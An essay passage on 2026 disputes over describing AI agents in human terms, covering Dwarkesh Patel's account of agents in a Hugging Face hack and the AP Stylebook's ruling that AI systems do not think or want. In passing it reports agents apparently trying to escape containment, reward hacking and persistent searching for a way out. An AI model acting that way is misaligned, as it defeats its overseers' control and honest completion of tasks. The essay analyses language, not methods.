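Two public quarrels in 2026 were about these questions. The first began in late August, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, an account of the Hugging Face attack in what he called plain English. According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, he divided the agents into three successive civilizations and compared two of them to Philip and Alexander of Macedon. Olson points out in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that neither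 of the reports Patel was explaining uses the word "civilizations". Patel also wrote about the frustration that agents "felt", and called the shutdown of an agent a form of "death".

The economist Christian Catalini replied that the model "did not want to escape" and that people should look at the race between AI companies instead. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thought the story could distract attention from lax safeguards. He also worried that it would lead some people to conclude that the agents were conscious and deserved legal rights. That worry depends on his view, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation, and if he is wrong, some of those people would be right.

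Patel defended himself in an addendum, writing that if he came across an alien species that behaved this way, he would not hesitate to call its collective a civilization. Gizmodo adds that the agents themselves used the words "collective", "swarm" and "sacrifice". But agents learn their words from human writing, so this is weak evidence. Olson quotes an agent that wrote "gut says… sacrifice", and sees no evidence that it felt anything or grasped what death is.

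Some of Patel's words are better supported than others. "Collaborated" is easy to support, because investigators have the agents' messages. "Sacrificed" is acceptable if it means that an agent knowingly gave up its own run to help the others, but it misleads anyone who imagines that the agent overcame a fear of dying. "Felt" needs evidence that Patel doesn't have. "Civilization" may be the least useful, since it's unclear what readers would expect from a "civilization" that they wouldn't expect from "a large group of cooperating agents."

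Olson overstates her case when she says that AI systems have no wants because they are made of computer code. People are made of cells and still have wants, so what a thing is made of doesn't settle the question. She prefers OpenAI's explanation, which mentions reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) and extreme persistence. That explanation is better than Patel's, but it also uses a word for a human trait, "persistence". The word is useful because it helps readers predict that the agents will keep going when a task is impossible.

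Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, also found Patel too dramatic and would rather read something like an official plane crash report. Such reports seem a good model, partly because crash investigators do write about what a pilot was trying to do when they have evidence for it.

*AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, which Shalizi and a co-author wrote for *The Economist*, rejects both the enthusiasts' view of AI as a machine god and the sceptics' view of it as a parrot. The essay compares language models to the oral poetry behind the *Iliad*. Bards recombined stock characters, phrases and situations instead of memorising thousands of lines, so every performance was different. A language model has absorbed a far larger stock, which includes practical knowledge as well as heroes, and an agent can act on the story as well as tell it. On this account, an agent might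 write about sacrifice because that is what comrades do at this point in an epic. But the agent has still given up its run, and if stock stories guide what agents do, then knowing the stories helps predict what agents will do, which is fairly close to Goedecke's view.

### What the style guide ruled on

The second dispute began on 23 September, when the Associated Press Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, posted that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand". It told journalists to avoid language that gives these systems human characteristics. Landymore (2026) collected the angry replies in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*.

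Alan Rozenshtein, who works at Anthropic, doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, cited an AP film review that said Optimus Prime, a robot in the *Transformers* films, mourns and loves. He argued that people routinely use such words without meaning them literally. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that AIs "*clearly* think and understand". He thought any definition that excluded systems able to solve famous open problems in mathematics had to be flawed. All three work for companies that sell language models and so have an interest in how newspapers describe the models, but that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

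Rozenshtein has a point, because the AP didn't need to make a metaphysical claim. A newspaper can forbid its reporters to call a defendant a murderer before the verdict without claiming that he is innocent. Similarly, the AP could have told journalists not to write that a chatbot "wants" something unless they can say what the chatbot did. The AP's sentence also groups together four verbs that need separate treatment. A system can want something in the sense of pursuing it, as Gowers's definition allows, but there is no agreed test for whether it feels. Dean Ball's argument from mathematics is about thinking and understanding, and doesn't address feeling.

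Shevlin's example is less convincing. Filmgoers know that Optimus Prime is fictional, so describing him in human terms doesn't mislead them, whereas Grok's apology fooled professional reporters.

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) sided with the AP. Its columnist, Anika Collier Navaroli, describes a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi because the child knew from an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. The child just had good pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation", and nobody would say the child had escaped containment. The story is a good joke about "going rogue" but an odd argument against human comparisons, because Navaroli says she sums up the recent AI incidents the same way, and motivation is close to the wanting that the AP had just ruled out. She also repeats advice from the AP that journalists can follow whatever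 they think about machine minds, which is to write instead about what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that people who dismiss AI argue about definitions and never get to the underlying issues. Part of the trouble is that both debates involve three separate questions, about what is true of the systems, what readers will infer, and which description best predicts the systems' behavior. People often answer a claim about one with a claim about another.

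| Claim | What it is about | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems do not want or understand anything (AP) | The systems | States inside a model that do the work of wants or of understanding |
| AI systems clearly think (Dean Ball) | The systems | Evidence that they solve hard problems by a process too unlike thought to deserve the name |
| Patel's story distracts people from lax safeguards (Seth) | Readers | People who read it blame OpenAI as much as people who read a dry report |
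| People use mental words without meaning them literally (Shevlin) | Readers | People who take a chatbot's apology as a real one |
| The agents' behaviour is hard to explain without words for intentions (Patel) | Prediction | Someone who avoids those words forecasts new cases just as well |

Patel's addendum is mostly about which descriptions help explain the agents' behavior, while Seth mostly objects to what the public will conclude from them. Both could be right. Thinking of an agent as "determined" to finish its task may help an engineer predict very well where it will look for a way out, but the same word in a headline may lead readers to believe that the agent suffers when it fails.

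Human vocabulary can also mislead even if it is literally true. If Dean Ball is right that chatbots think, "The chatbot thinks you can stop taking the tablets" would be literally true, but it could still lead a patient to trust the chatbot more than a doctor would advise.
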